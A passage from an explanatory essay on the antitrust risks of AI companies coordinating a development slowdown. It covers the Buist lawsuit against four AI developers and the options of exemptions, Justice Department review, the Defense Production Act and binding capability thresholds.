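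Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. If courts accept that reasoning, a company that publicly asks for permission may be giving plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

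The alleged harm is unusual because subscription prices haven't risen. The plaintiffs argue that customers pay for continuing improvements, so slower improvement at the same price is an overcharge. They concede that the effect had not yet reached the companies' products when they sued.

The plaintiffs have better evidence that the companies talked than that they agreed on a pace. The essay did not specify a pace, and Anthropic and Google both released stronger models within ten weeks. OpenAI paused training, but said the reason was failures in its own systems. The working group could matter more, because the plaintiffs may be able to demand its records if the case gets past the early stages.

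Levine reports that by 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded, and the court had not certified a class. OpenAI's response was due on 14 October, and the other three companies' were due a day later. The court has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December 2026, so it is still far from deciding whether there was an illegal agreement.

Meta, which refused to coordinate, is not a defendant. A follower that stays out of a slowdown therefore avoids both the legal risk and the lost time. The suit may encourage the other companies to keep their statements vague, because a stated limit on development speed would be easier to present as an agreement.

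### What government involvement would change

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But the two requests are compatible, because a company might want an exemption to cover the years before a safety law takes effect.

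Critics of large companies are also suspicious of an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they propose a structure for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that reduce competition.

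The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the law already allows companies to cooperate in some ways. Much of this cooperation involves research and information rather than the pace of development. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) describes a law that guarantees joint research will be judged under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual harm. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output, and Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for temporary limits tied to specific dangers. Another law protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats. It is uncertain how far that protection extends, and an article in ProMarket argues that an alliance of AI companies formed to share security information risks breaking Section 1.

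Companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a proposed agreement in advance. A favourable letter would reassure them about federal enforcement, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. So the guidance most of the Chamber's experts wanted would not have prevented a suit like *Buist*, although it might have influenced the judge.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. The federal government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it for an AI slowdown would require the president's support, and Trump has rejected the idea of a slowdown.

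A binding law would change the most. Felstead argues that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if Congress required developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist* say they don't object to companies asking for regulation, or even for an exemption. Congress could also openly set unequal terms, such as later deadlines for smaller developers or a tax on the leader to fund smaller developers' safety work, without any company paying a competitor to hold back.

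Governments could also put pressure on companies outside an agreement. Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol lost access to trade in the chemicals it controlled, and a government could similarly reserve advanced chips for companies that accept inspections. If the leading AI companies instead agreed among themselves to cut off a rival's chip supply, they could face a second antitrust claim, for an illegal boycott.
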